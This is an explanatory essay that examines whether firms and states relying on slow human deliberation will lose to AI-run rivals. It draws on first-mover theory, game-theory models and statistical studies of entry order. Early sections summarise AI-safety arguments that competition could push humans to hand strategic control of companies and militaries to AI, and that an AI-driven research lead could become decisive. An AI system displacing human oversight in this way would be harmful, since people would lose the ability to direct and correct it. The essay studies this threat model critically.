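# First-mover advantage and the value of strategic speed: what the evidence says about slow human deliberation and AI-run rivals

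## The claim that slow deliberation loses, and the terms needed to test it

First-mover advantage is the profit, market share or survival that a firm gains from being first into a market, apart from what it gains from its other strengths. The idea comes from business strategy, where Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery laid out the standard theory in 1988. Scholars of war ask a similar question about states that strike first or field a new weapon first. In the last few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have extended the idea. They argue that AI systems will soon make strategic decisions in a fraction of the time people take, so firms and governments that still rely on human deliberation will lose to rivals that don't. On this view, competition alone could cause humans to lose control of companies and armies, without any revolt by machines.

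The argument depends on the assumption that whoever moves earlier or decides faster usually wins. Management researchers have tested that assumption since the 1980s, with mixed results.

### The claim as its holders make it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that firms and armies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions "will find themselves outpaced by competitors who do". (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) In its account, each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence on AI. Firms replace human managers with AI, though nobody set out to surrender authority, because holding back "courts immediate economic disadvantage". Governments do the same through a series of sensible-looking steps, because a military without AI would be outmatched.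 Hendrycks had already written in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes the same pressure on a chief executive whose competitors use AI aides to make "faster, better decisions" and a commander whose enemy has AI-enhanced command and control, both of whom have to delegate even though they don't want to.

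In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI-run firms will be better as well as faster than human-run ones, and his case rests at least as much on their being better. He imagines a company in which AIs do all the work and all the managing, and claims that such firms will grow, coordinate and improve at unprecedented speed. His main reason is that a firm could copy its best engineer, a whole team that works well together, or its chief executive, as many times as its computers could run. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which could simulate how a regulator would react to an acquisition and then weigh a thousand alternative strategies in five minutes. The AI in Patel's essay therefore deliberates far more than a human board, in less time, so on his account a slower firm wouldn't have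 the advantage of thinking harder. But Patel is only "25% sure" that his sketch is roughly right, and he doesn't think that the first fully automated firm must take over the economy. A company that grows too large can lose touch with what customers will pay for, and profits and losses correct it.

The consultancy BCG made a related claim in an October 2025 article about "AI-only" firms. The article imagines an insurance executive who wakes to find that a company with no employees has launched, with premiums 50% lower and claims settled in minutes. Within hours, the insurer's share price has plunged. In an AI-only firm, a decision by the AI chief executive could take effect instantly across every agent, and the firm could set strategy "weekly, not annually". BCG sells advice to executives worried about such rivals, so its claims call for some caution, but the article acknowledges that no true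 AI-only firm exists. BCG doesn't know whether one will appear in five years or fifteen. It expects the first in digital businesses such as software and algorithmic trading, and assumes that human founders would still set the mission and sign the contracts. In the insurance example, half-price premiums would frighten the insurer's shareholders even if the new company took a year over every decision.

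Paul Cheek makes a narrower claim in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an extract from his 2026 book. He writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop for decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". His examples are price changes, supply routes and customer queries, and he says explicitly that he doesn't mean all decisions. Deciding whether to enter a new market is different from setting a day's prices. Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2026) make a broader claim in *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn’t Work in the AI Era*, arguing that success will depend on how fast companies spot signals, decide and execute.

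Governments use this language too. In a January AI strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and tells its staff to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". The department wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of public release, and it accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. The memorandum is about how fast the department fields AI and does not propose removing human deliberation from strategy.

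### One company and its rivals

Testing any of this requires several kinds of speed that everyday talk runs together. An invented company helps to keep them apart.

Tarnell makes hearing aids. In January its managers start to consider an aid that translates foreign speech as the wearer listens, which nobody yet sells. They order a market forecast, wait a month for it, argue about price and risk, and take the plan to the board, which commits at the end of May. Decision speed is how quickly an organisation gets from starting to consider a strategic choice to committing to it. Tarnell takes five months. Four of those are deliberation time, the part of a move's total duration that humans spend weighing and approving it, which excludes the month spent waiting for the forecast. Implementation speed is how quickly the organisation carries out its decision. Tarnell needs another nineteen months,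 fourteen for engineering and manufacture and five for regulatory approval, so the aid reaches the shops two years after managers first considered it.

Tarnell is now the first mover, or pioneer: the first firm to sell a product in a new market. (Among states, the first mover is the first to strike or to field a technology.) Its competitor Vessby takes the new aid apart, reads customers' complaints, and releases its own aid nine months after Tarnell's, winning sales from Tarnell. A rival like Vessby, which enters soon after the first mover and builds on what the first mover has revealed, is a fast follower. The nine months are Tarnell's lead time, the interval between the first mover's entry and the arrival of an effective rival. If Vessby's aid had mistranslated everything, Tarnell's lead time would have continued, because Vessby would not have been an effective rival. A third firm enters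 four years after Tarnell. Entry order is a firm's rank in the sequence of entrants, so the three firms rank first, second and third, but the ranking doesn't show that Vessby entered nine months after Tarnell and the third firm more than three years after Vessby.

Response speed is how quickly an organisation answers a rival's move. When Vessby cuts its price, for example, Tarnell takes six weeks to match the cut. A firm's response speed can differ from its speed by other measures, so a company that spends five months on a new product may well answer a price cut in an afternoon.

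An AI-run rival is a competing firm or state in which AI makes strategic decisions without waiting for human approval. Many organizations that use AI heavily don't fit this definition. If Tarnell's engineers let AI do most of the design work while its board still deliberates over strategy, Tarnell has raised its implementation speed but is not AI-run.

### Three links

In these terms, the claim that slow deliberation loses has three steps: AI-run rivals decide faster, faster decisions produce earlier effective moves, and earlier moves win a lasting lead.

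The claim that AI-run rivals decide faster is probably the safest of the three links for a single decision, but it has to hold for whole organisations. Cheek describes a "reliability tax" when a firm first deploys an AI agent. Its people spend more time auditing the output than they would have spent doing the work, so things get slower before they get faster. An organisation that never gets past the auditing is not AI-run in the sense above. The most direct evidence on this link comes from markets and other contests in which machines already decide, and from trials in which researchers gave an AI the strategist's job.

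How much sooner a company can make an effective move by deciding faster depends on how much of the move's duration was deliberation. If an AI-run rival starts on the same day as Tarnell, with equally good engineers and the same regulator, but decides instantly, it saves four months of deliberation and reaches the shops after twenty months instead of twenty-four. If AI also speeds up the ordinary work tenfold for both companies, the fifteen months of forecasting, engineering and manufacture shrink to a month and a half, while the regulator still takes five months. Tarnell then needs ten and a half months and the rival six and a half. Without the regulator, Tarnell would need five and a half months and the rival one and a half.

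In symbols, let *D* be deliberation time, *W* the work that AI can speed up by a factor *k*, and *F* the waiting that nobody can shorten. The human-run firm takes *D* + *W*/*k* + *F*, the AI-run firm takes *W*/*k* + *F*, and the first divided by the second is

1 + *D* / (*W*/*k* + *F*).

The head start is four months in every case. The ratio rises from 1.2 to about 1.6, or to about 3.7 without the regulator. As *k* grows, the ratio approaches 1 + *D*/*F*, which is 1.8 for Tarnell. If *F* is zero, it grows without limit. This is the strongest form of the claim, because as AI gets better at everything else, human deliberation takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

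The example also shows how much depends on *F*. The regulator's five months are about a fifth of Tarnell's original two years but about three quarters of the accelerated rival's six and a half months. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that mandatory authorisation delays hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately, because an efficient agent has little unproductive searching to do while it waits. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, given the time that experiments, supply chains and regulation take.

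The word "effective" also matters, because a rival gains nothing by rushing out an aid that doesn't work. The main evidence on this link comes from studies of how quickly executives decide and how their companies then perform.

The last link, from an earlier move to a lasting lead, has the longest research record. The evidence comes from theory, statistical studies of entry order, market histories, measurements of how soon imitators arrive, and the experience of states with first strikes and new weapons. For the lead to last, Tarnell has to turn its head start into an advantage that Vessby can't undo, such as patents, loyal customers or cheaper production.

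Some writers expect AI leads to compound, and so to last even where other leads have not. Chan and colleagues consider what happens once AI does all the research that goes into better AI. Their model uses the return to research effort, *r*, which measures whether growth in the AI workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates they use, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A four-month lead would then be worth more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind *r* are thin and the model is stylised, and add that the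 spread of technology to rivals could help to keep power in check. Hendrycks and colleagues think that first-mover advantage in such a race might persist "for years—or indefinitely". This argument applies to whoever automates AI research first, not to companies in other markets, such as makers of hearing aids.

All three links have to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a 51% chance. Human-run firms could also lose in other ways. BCG's imaginary insurer, for example, wins on price. If real AI-run firms did the same, human-run competitors would still be in trouble, but cutting their deliberation time wouldn't save them.

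### Three ways to misread the record

Much of the evidence on the last two links is statistical and can mislead in the same few ways. A correlation means that two things tend to vary together, such as early entry and a large market share. By itself, it does not show whether one caused the other or something else caused both.

Survivor bias occurs when a sample leaves out the firms that failed. Suppose four small companies sold translating hearing aids before Tarnell and went bankrupt. A researcher who surveys the industry ten years later finds Tarnell, large and prosperous, and records it as the pioneer. Pioneering then looks more successful than it was, because the sample omits the four earlier firms.

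A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by which firms choose to move first, rather than by moving first itself. Perhaps Tarnell entered first because it had the best engineers and the most cash, and would have led the market even if it had entered third. Any comparison of AI-run firms with human-run ones will have the same problem. The results will make AI look better at running companies than it is if well-managed companies are the first to hand decisions to it, and worse if desperate companies are.

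### Some disadvantage and a decisive one

People who claim that slow deliberation loses differ on how much harm it does, though their alarming verbs make the difference easy to miss. The milder claim is that strict human oversight puts a firm at a significant competitive disadvantage. Tarnell might earn a little less on each aid than an AI-run rival and could continue that way for decades, as many firms do despite high wages or an awkward location. The stronger claim is that the disadvantage is decisive, meaning that it removes a firm from the market or leaves a state unable to resist. "Outpaced" could describe either disadvantage, while "outcompeted" suggests a decisive one.

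Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two tiers of military advantage for states. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but the adversaries' nuclear deterrent would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. The monopoly is decisive by the definition above. Subnuclear dominance is harder to classify, because the weaker side could lose most contests and still have a nuclear threat that the stronger side must respect. Chan and colleagues are describing the larger kind of loss when they write that a state could use an intelligence explosion, a sudden AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, to turn "a modest lead" in military research or operations into a decisive one.

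A small disadvantage can also become decisive if it accumulates. If an AI-run rival starts at Tarnell's size and grows 2% a year relative to it, the rival is twice as large after 35 years. At 20% a year, that takes about four years. Over 35 years, Tarnell's directors would have time to watch, copy what works and change their minds more than once about how much to delegate. In four years, at the board's current pace, they might launch two products. But being half a rival's size is not necessarily decisive, since a firm with half its rival's sales is still in business, and a state with half its rival's economy may still be able to deter an attack.

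## Theory: when moving first pays and when waiting pays

Whether a four-month head start leaves an AI-run rival slightly ahead of Tarnell or permanently in charge depends on what the rival can do in that time. Lieberman and Montgomery built their theory around that kind of question. They had found that they and other academics disagreed about what "first-mover advantage" meant, so they asked how being early could give a firm an advantage (*First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, 1998). *First Movers Advantages* (1988) identified three mechanisms: technological leadership, preemption of scarce assets, and the costs that buyers incur when they switch brands. The 1998 paper added network effects. Their 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, argues that a pioneer probably has no advantage in a market with none of the four.

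### What lets a lead last

A technological leader learns or patents something that rivals can't quickly match. In memory chips, Samsung first built up its technical skills, which took a lot of outside resources. It then entered each new generation of chip before its rivals, charged high prices while it had little competition, and spent the profits on reaching the next generation first. It is hard to separate the effect of Samsung's early entry from the effect of its skills, because its skills let it enter early and the profits from entering early paid for more skills. Surveys of American manufacturers found that lead time and the learning curve (the fall in costs as a firm gains experience) typically mattered more than patents in protecting a technical lead.

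Preemption means acquiring a scarce asset before anyone else can. Decades ago, when the US Justice Department filed an antitrust complaint against International Nickel, Time reported that the company and its subsidiaries owned 90% of the world's nickel ore. The price of nickel had not moved in 18 years, while Alcoa, also a monopolist, had cut the price of aluminium from 24 cents a pound to 14. Those figures show the value of controlling a scarce input, but not how much of that control International Nickel owed to arriving early. The scarce asset can also be a place in buyers' minds. Beefeater was the first premium gin in the United States and Gordon's was the first in Britain, and each entered the other's market later. Researchers found that shoppers in Trondheim, Norway, kept favouring the first discount grocery chain even though its rivals' shops were much the same.

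Switching costs are the money and effort a customer needs to change supplier, such as retraining staff, replacing software and checking that the new supplier is good. Airlines create them on purpose with frequent-flyer programmes. If audiologists have spent a month learning Tarnell's fitting software, Vessby has to offer a hearing aid that is enough better than Tarnell's to justify another month of learning.

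A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. eBay, which Lieberman and Montgomery count among the successful pioneers, becomes more useful to sellers as it gains buyers, and to buyers as it gains sellers. But network effects help whichever firm has the network, and that may not be the first mover. CBS introduced colour television, but its system failed, largely because its sets couldn't receive the existing black-and-white programmes and existing sets couldn't receive its colour broadcasts. Colour television took off only when RCA brought out a version that worked with the sets people already owned.

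### What early entrants give away

A later entrant can free-ride on the first mover's spending. If Tarnell persuades the public that a hearing aid can translate and gets audiologists to stock it, Vessby benefits without paying for that work. Later entrants can also free-ride on knowledge. Technical details leak through employees who change jobs, published research, plant tours and reverse engineering, and imitators have usually spent less than the firms they copied. A steep learning curve doesn't always keep them out. Lieberman studied 39 chemical industries in which experience cut costs sharply and found that latecomers still entered because the production methods had spread.

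A follower can also wait to see what customers want and which technology works. Pioneers have to guess, and Lieberman and Montgomery point out that they may guess wrong and build up skills and equipment of little use to the market that eventually develops. In many industries, firms try several designs before most of them converge on one, and a firm that enters at that point skips the failed experiments. Google entered internet search several years after the pioneers. A pioneer may also depend on products that other companies haven't finished developing. Adner and Kapoor found that makers of lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips, did badly when they entered a new generation early if the masks and light-sensitive coatings that other companies supplied weren't ready.

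A pioneer that nobody has imitated can also lose its lead when technology or demand changes. American Viscose made rayon and failed to recognise polyester's potential. Docutel pioneered the automatic teller machine, but computer systems replaced its machines when banks came to need electronic transfers of funds.

Firms that do see the change may still not respond, because of incumbent inertia. They have sunk money into factories that make the old product, they don't want a new product to reduce the old one's sales, and their routines are hard to change. Digital Equipment Corporation was very successful as a minicomputer pioneer but failed when personal computers arrived. Slow deliberation might be part of such inertia, but the fear of losing existing sales comes from incentives. An AI chief executive with the same factories and the same profitable old product would have the same incentives,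 however quickly it made decisions.

Lieberman and Montgomery suspected that the advantages of following might be as important as those of pioneering, and concluded that no simple advice about timing was possible. A fast follower must do its own research and watch the market closely long before it enters, and it can still find that the pioneer is entrenched or that other followers have filled the market. The better role depends partly on a firm's strengths. Lieberman and Montgomery expected firms strong in product development to gain from going first, and firms strong in manufacturing and marketing to gain from entering later.

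### Games that reward the first move and games that punish it

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, whether it pays to move first or to wait varies with what the players are choosing.

Suppose Tarnell and Vessby make identical aids at no cost, and each chooses how many to produce. The price in dollars is 1,200 minus the total number of aids. If they choose at the same moment, each makes 400, the price is $400, and each earns $160,000. If Tarnell can commit first, it makes 600. Vessby's best reply is to make only 300, since making more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. The price is then $300, and Tarnell earns $180,000 and Vessby $90,000. Moving first pays here because Tarnell's output is already fixed when Vessby chooses its own.

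Now suppose that the aids differ a little and the firms choose prices. Each firm sells 1,000 aids, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus 0.8 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge about $833 and earn about $694,000. If Tarnell has to announce first, it charges about $1,029, knowing that a high price will encourage Vessby to charge more too. Tarnell then earns about $721,000, more than when they set prices simultaneously. But Vessby gains more, because it can see Tarnell's price and undercut it. It charges about $912 and earns about $831,000.

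The formulas behind the pricing example come from *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004), which credits Esther Gal-Or's 1985 work and other papers of that decade with the finding that the second mover does best in price competition. Both firms would rather follow, but the paper concludes that the one with lower costs will go first, because it risks more by waiting. That firm might well be the AI-run one.

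More generally, *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) links the advantage of leading or following to how each player's choice affects the other's payoff. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, Gal-Or (1987) studied firms that choose quantities, where the leader normally has the advantage, and assumed that each firm has some private knowledge of demand. The leader's output then reveals what it knows, so it cuts production to make demand look weak. The follower sees through this and, over a wide range of conditions, earns more than the leader. In Rasmusen and Yoon's model of market entry, a poorly informed firm may want to wait and copy a well-informed one, which gives the well-informed firm a reason to wait too.

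Contests, in which players spend effort or money to win a prize, also favour early movers in some cases and late movers in others. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes the economist Toomas Hinnosaar's prediction that with three or more players, earlier movers invest more, win more often and earn more. *Competing for market shares* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment on rivals who divide a market in proportion to what they invest. The experiment was designed so that the order of moves gave no material reason to commit early, but second movers still had an advantage. They knew how much the first movers had invested, and many first movers held back, apparently hoping that the second movers would do the same.

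The argument about slow deliberation resembles a different kind of game, in which players choose when to act and each wants to act just before the other. Suppose entering a market costs 80 in August and 5 less each month, down to 60 in December. The first firm to enter gets a market worth 100, and the second makes a profit of 20 whenever it enters. A firm that enters first in December makes 40. But if Vessby expects Tarnell to enter in December, it will enter in November and make 35. Tarnell would then do better to enter in October, and so on back to August, when the first mover pays 80 and makes 20, the same as the follower. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' profits, though the result doesn't hold in general for three or more firms. They also found that when the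 gain from moving first is small enough, both firms may adopt the technology late, which leaves both better off.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. A firm that can see it will stay behind has no reason to spend money on the race. If it can leapfrog, for instance through a lucky discovery that puts it closer to the patent than the leader, it keeps competing, and a small head start is no longer enough to keep it out. Of all these models, this one most strongly supports the idea that a few months could be decisive, but only where the laggard can't leapfrog.

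### Why going faster costs more

The first mover in the August race paid 80 for something that would have cost 60 in December. One reason haste is expensive is what strategy researchers call time compression diseconomies. Doing the same thing in less time costs more, and each further month saved usually costs more than the last. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, used this to help explain why some firms are hard to imitate. In their view, the assets that matter most are ones a firm has to build up and can't simply buy.

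Suppose Tarnell's fourteen months of engineering and manufacture would cost $14 million, and that halving the time doubles the cost. Seven months would then cost $28 million, and three and a half months $56 million. Each of the first seven months saved adds $2 million, and each of the next three and a half adds $8 million. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* attributes the rising cost of speed to how resources build up over time, including the length of each cycle of work and limits on how much an organisation can absorb at once. For example, ten teams of audiologists can't learn from a year of patients' complaints in five weeks, because the patients won't have made most of those complaints yet.

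These costs protect a firm that started early and took its time. Vessby can't buy three years of experience in one year. But the costs also fall on a firm that rushes to be first. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm that waits gives up profit it could have taken from its rival, but pays less to buy the technology and adjust to it.

In Tarnell's timetable, doing ordinary work ten times faster added no cost, but in practice it might. AI could lower the cost at every speed, so that finishing in three and a half months costs what finishing in fourteen used to, but finishing even sooner would probably still cost more. Deciding faster, by contrast, frees up time. If the board commits in January instead of May, Tarnell can reach the shops four months sooner, or keep the old launch date and spend the extra four months on cheaper, slower engineering.

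### What waiting is worth

Committing in January has its own cost if the board would have learned something by May. Take an investment of 100 that will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal probability. Its average value is 110, so a firm that acts now makes 10 on average. A firm that waits finds out which value is the true one and invests only if it is 180. Meanwhile rivals have taken a share *c* of the value. On average, waiting earns

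0.5 × (180(1 − *c*) − 100) = 40 − 90*c*.

If rivals take nothing, waiting earns 40, four times as much as acting now. If they take a fifth, it earns 22. Waiting and acting now earn the same when *c* is one third, and above that the firm should act now. Once *c* passes four ninths, too little is left to justify investing even after good news, so a firm that waits keeps its money and earns zero.

The more uncertain the investment, the more waiting is worth. If the two possible values are 220 and nothing, the average is still 110 and acting now still earns 10. But the return from waiting rises to 60 − 110*c*, which is more than acting now earns if *c* is below about 45%.

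If the first mover takes everything (*c* = 1), waiting earns nothing, so a firm with no competitor ready to move should invest at once for an average gain of 10. If two firms each invest 100 and have an equal chance of capturing the whole market, each can expect half of 110, or 55, and so loses 45 on average. If the bad outcome is worth 10 instead of 40, the average value of the investment falls to 95, below the 100 invested, and even a firm that is certain to be first should stay out. Acting can therefore lose money even when waiting earns nothing. Steg and Thijssen, who study such choices as "real options", note that competition to be first drastically reduces the value of being able to wait.

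In this example, all of the gain from waiting comes from what the firm finds out. If four months of board meetings teach the firm nothing new, waiting just changes its average gain from 10 to 10 − 110*c*, which is lower if the firm loses anything to rivals.

It also matters where the information comes from. Some of it comes from analysis, such as a better forecast, a closer reading of the regulations, or an argument that exposes a flaw in the plan. An AI-run rival might do all of that in an afternoon, as the AI chief executive in Dwarkesh Patel's essay does. It would then collect something close to the full 40 while a human board was still choosing between 10 and 40 − 90*c*. But if the only way to find out is to see whether customers buy the product, the AI also has to wait for them or act on the same even odds. Even then it could gain from speed, because a firm that can commit within a day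 of the news loses less to rivals than one that needs months. Fast decisions can therefore reduce the loss from waiting, and an AI-run rival might use its speed to follow.

### Calm and rough waters

The market determines how large *c* is and how long a pioneer keeps its gains. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed in 2005 and 2007 that what matters most is how fast the technology and the market change. Lieberman and Montgomery set out the four combinations of fast and slow change in their chapter.

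| | Technology | Market | Example | Prospects for the first mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm waters | Slow | Slow | Scotch tape | A lasting lead, if one of the four mechanisms is present |
| The market leads | Slow | Fast | Sewing machines | A good chance of a lasting lead, for a firm that can serve each new group of buyers |
| The technology leads | Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | Little advantage, early or late |
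| Rough waters | Fast | Fast | Personal computers | Little lasting advantage, perhaps a quick profit for a firm that gets out in time |

When technology changes slowly, a pioneer's main threat is imitators, which it can hold off with patents, loyal customers or a good distribution network. If technology is changing quickly, a later entrant can sell something better instead of a copy. This threat is greatest when most buyers agree on what "better" means, as they do about the sharpness of a photograph. When tastes differ, the pioneer can keep the customers who prefer its version.

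The framework doesn't define "slow" and "fast" exactly, and Lieberman and Montgomery call it very qualitative, though researchers have since tested it on mobile telephony. If taken at face value, it predicts that first movers will keep their leads least often in fast-changing fields. BCG expects the first AI-only firms to appear in two such fields, software and algorithmic trading, which suggests that slow deliberation may be less of a handicap against them than is claimed. If AI also speeds up technical progress elsewhere, more markets will resemble the fast-changing one for digital cameras and fewer the slow-changing one for Scotch tape, and each lead should be worth less.

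Slow firms would still be at risk in such markets. A company there has to choose well with each new generation of product, and one that takes five months over every choice could be late each time. It would then lose ground even if none of its rivals kept the lead for long.

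## Statistical studies of entry order and company performance

Theory explains how a head start could last. To find out how often it does, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s began comparing companies that entered markets early with those that entered late. The early entrants had larger market shares on average, but it is much less clear that they made more money.

### Pioneers hold larger shares

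Much of the evidence comes from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of business units. Each unit sells one kind of product or service to an identified group of customers and faces clearly defined competitors. Someone who works in the unit classifies it as a pioneer ("one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services"), an early follower (which entered while the market was still growing) or a late entrant (which joined a more established market). Several businesses in one market can therefore count as pioneers. Vessby might well call itself one, though it reached the shops nine months after Tarnell.

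According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, several PIMS studies found average market shares of around 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) gives the corresponding averages as 29%, 17% and 12% among 371 mature consumer-goods businesses, and 29%, 21% and 15% among 1,209 mature industrial-goods businesses. More than 80% of the consumer-goods pioneers had been in their markets for at least 20 years, so a lead in share can last a long time.

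Entry order alone accounts for 18% of the variation in market share among the consumer businesses and 9% among the industrial ones. That is a lot for something that happened decades earlier, though other causes account for most of the variation. A late entrant with 12% of a mature market is at a disadvantage, but not a decisive one. However, the averages include only followers that were still trading, so they can't show how often entering late drove a company out of business.

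For some goods there is a simple formula. Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, report that an entrant's market share, divided by the first entrant's share, is roughly one over the square root of its rank:

share of *n*th entrant / share of first entrant ≈ 1/√*n*

The second entrant gets about 0.707 times the first entrant's share, and the third gets about 0.577 times. In a market with only three firms, their shares are therefore about 44%, 31% and 25%. With six firms, the first entrant gets about 27% and the last gets about 11%.

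The rule covers consumer packaged goods and prescription anti-ulcer drugs. The figures for packaged goods come from a 1986 study in which Urban and three co-authors examined 129 brands in 36 categories, such as chewing gum, freeze-dried coffee and furniture polish. They controlled for advertising spending and for how well each brand suited what buyers wanted. They estimated that to catch up with the pioneer, a second entrant would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much on advertising or offer a product that buyers who considered both brands preferred by a margin of 36%. Robinson and colleagues point out that the extra advertising is unlikely to be profitable. A better product is the more promising way to beat an earlier one, although major improvements get harder to find as a market matures.

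The square-root rule also leaves out time. Vessby gets 71% of Tarnell's share whether it arrives nine months or nine years later. That can't be quite right, because Huff and Robinson found in 34 categories of packaged goods that a longer lead time meant a larger penalty for later entrants. In Hurwitz and Caves's study of 56 drugs whose patents had expired, each extra year of lead time, measured as effective patent life, was worth about 1.6 percentage points of market share. At that rate, the four months that an AI-run rival saves by not deliberating would be worth about half a point. But if those four months decide which of two firms enters first, they would be worth about 17 points, because the rule gives the first firm about 59% of the market and the second about 41%. Neither figure can be safely applied to hearing aids, and the true value probably lies somewhere between them.

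Later entrants in packaged goods usually level off quickly at a smaller market share than the pioneer's. In eight categories that began in the 1980s, including microwave popcorn and wine coolers, the typical second entrant reached 94% of its long-run share within sixteen weeks and then stayed near that level. One reason is that fewer people ever tried the later brands. Early entry had nearly twice as strong an effect on whether shoppers tried a brand as on whether they bought it again.

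Makadok (1998), in *Can first-mover and early-mover advantages be sustained in an industry*, tested whether such leads last when a product is easy to copy. He studied money market mutual funds, which invest in safe, short-term debt. Fund companies can enter the business easily, and rivals can easily imitate any new type of fund. Lieberman and Montgomery give the average market shares as 29.2% for first movers, 19.2% for second movers and 5.7% for third movers, with still smaller shares for later entrants. The third mover had only a fifth of the first mover's share, whereas the square-root rule would have given it nearly three fifths. Makadok concluded that early movers had a moderately sustainable advantage in share and a highly sustainable one in pricing. Even when a rival copies a fund, customers may stay with the original because they trust the name or don't bother to move their money.

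Leads are even larger in medicines. Hurwitz and Caves studied 29 original patent holders whose patents had expired and found that they still had an average of 63% of their markets, even though they charged 127% more than makers of generic versions of the same drug. Doctors seem to have kept prescribing the brand names they knew. Robinson and colleagues add that generics have competed more successfully since a 1984 change in American law.

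Pioneers' market shares decline slowly. Brown and Lattin modelled a market in which the second brand arrives five years after the first and the third after twenty. When the market is 25 years old, the three brands have shares of 41%, 36% and 24%. Their shares would eventually settle at 36%, 33% and 31%.

### Profit is another matter

A large market share is worth having if it brings in money, but pioneers may pay too much for theirs. Robinson and colleagues collected average returns on investment for businesses of different ages.

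| Age of business | Pioneers | Early followers | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years | −23% | −17% | −17% |
| Years five to eight | 21% | 18% | 9% |
| Mature, consumer goods | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Mature, industrial goods | 24% | 19% | 15% |

On average, all groups of entrants lose money at first, and pioneers lose the most. Among 177 start-up ventures, half of the first entrants spent more than 50% of their sales revenue on research and development in the first two years, compared with 11% of early followers. From the fifth year on, pioneers are more profitable. But the figures for each period cover a different set of businesses, all of them survivors, and entry order accounts for only 2 to 3% of the variation in profitability among mature businesses. The averages also don't account for the possibility that better companies were more likely to pioneer.

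Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, did allow for it and reached a different answer from the same database. They too found that pioneers sold more, but pioneers also had higher costs. Being first raised profit for about 12 to 14 years, depending on the sample and the measure of profit, and lowered it after that. Over the long term, the extra costs outweighed the extra sales on average, in both consumer and industrial goods.

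Boulding and Christen used instrumental variables to remove the selection effect. An instrument is something that influences whether a firm pioneers but affects its profit in no other way. For a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator draws lots to decide whose hearing aids it will review first. Half the makers are well managed, and their return is 8 percentage points higher than the others', whenever they enter. Of the well-managed makers, 80% pioneer if they draw an early slot and 40% if they draw a late one. Of the others, 40% pioneer with an early slot and none with a late one. Pioneering lowers any maker's return by 2.5 points, from 24% to 21.5% if it is well managed and from 16% to 13.5% if it isn't.

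Pioneers earn 19.5% on average and followers earn 18.7%, but pioneering only seems profitable here because so many of the pioneers are well managed. Makers who drew early slots earn 18.5% on average, and those who drew late slots earn 19.5%. Because the slots were drawn at random, this one-point gap must come from pioneering. Of the makers with early slots, 60% pioneer, compared with 20% of those with late slots. Dividing −1 by the difference of 0.4 gives the true effect of pioneering, −2.5 points.

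Companies don't enter markets in random order. Boulding and Christen used statistical methods for data that follow the same businesses over several years, which build instruments from recorded features of each business that change over time. These methods work only if those features are unrelated to the hidden strengths whose effect the researcher is trying to remove, and nobody can fully check that.

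The correction can also favor pioneers. When Kalyanaram and Urban treated entry order as a choice in their data on packaged goods, the estimated loss of market share from entering late increased. Other researchers found that pioneers and followers had different skills, but not that pioneers were stronger overall. The two corrected results are compatible because a firm can gain more customers by going first than the raw figures suggest and still spend too much to win and keep them.

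Boulding and Christen's results are harder to reconcile with the simple averages. The averages show pioneers doing worst in their first four years, when Boulding and Christen find them ahead, and best in maturity, when Boulding and Christen find them behind. The first mismatch may arise because the figures for young businesses come from separate samples, and selection could explain the second. The results on costs also conflict with earlier PIMS studies, which found that pioneers had small savings of 1 to 2% in purchasing, manufacturing and distribution. The corrected estimate deserves more weight than a raw average, but it depends on the validity of its instruments.

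Some of the higher costs may come from what pioneers do to keep their market share. Robinson and colleagues found that a broad range of products was among the pioneers' most durable advantages. When Quaker Oats launched a chewy granola bar, for example, it brought out four flavours at once, which strained its factories but helped it stay the leader in granola snacks. Boulding and Christen (2009) point out in *Pioneering Plus a Broad Product Line Strategy* that whether a broad range makes a pioneer more profitable than its followers also depends on how it affects costs.

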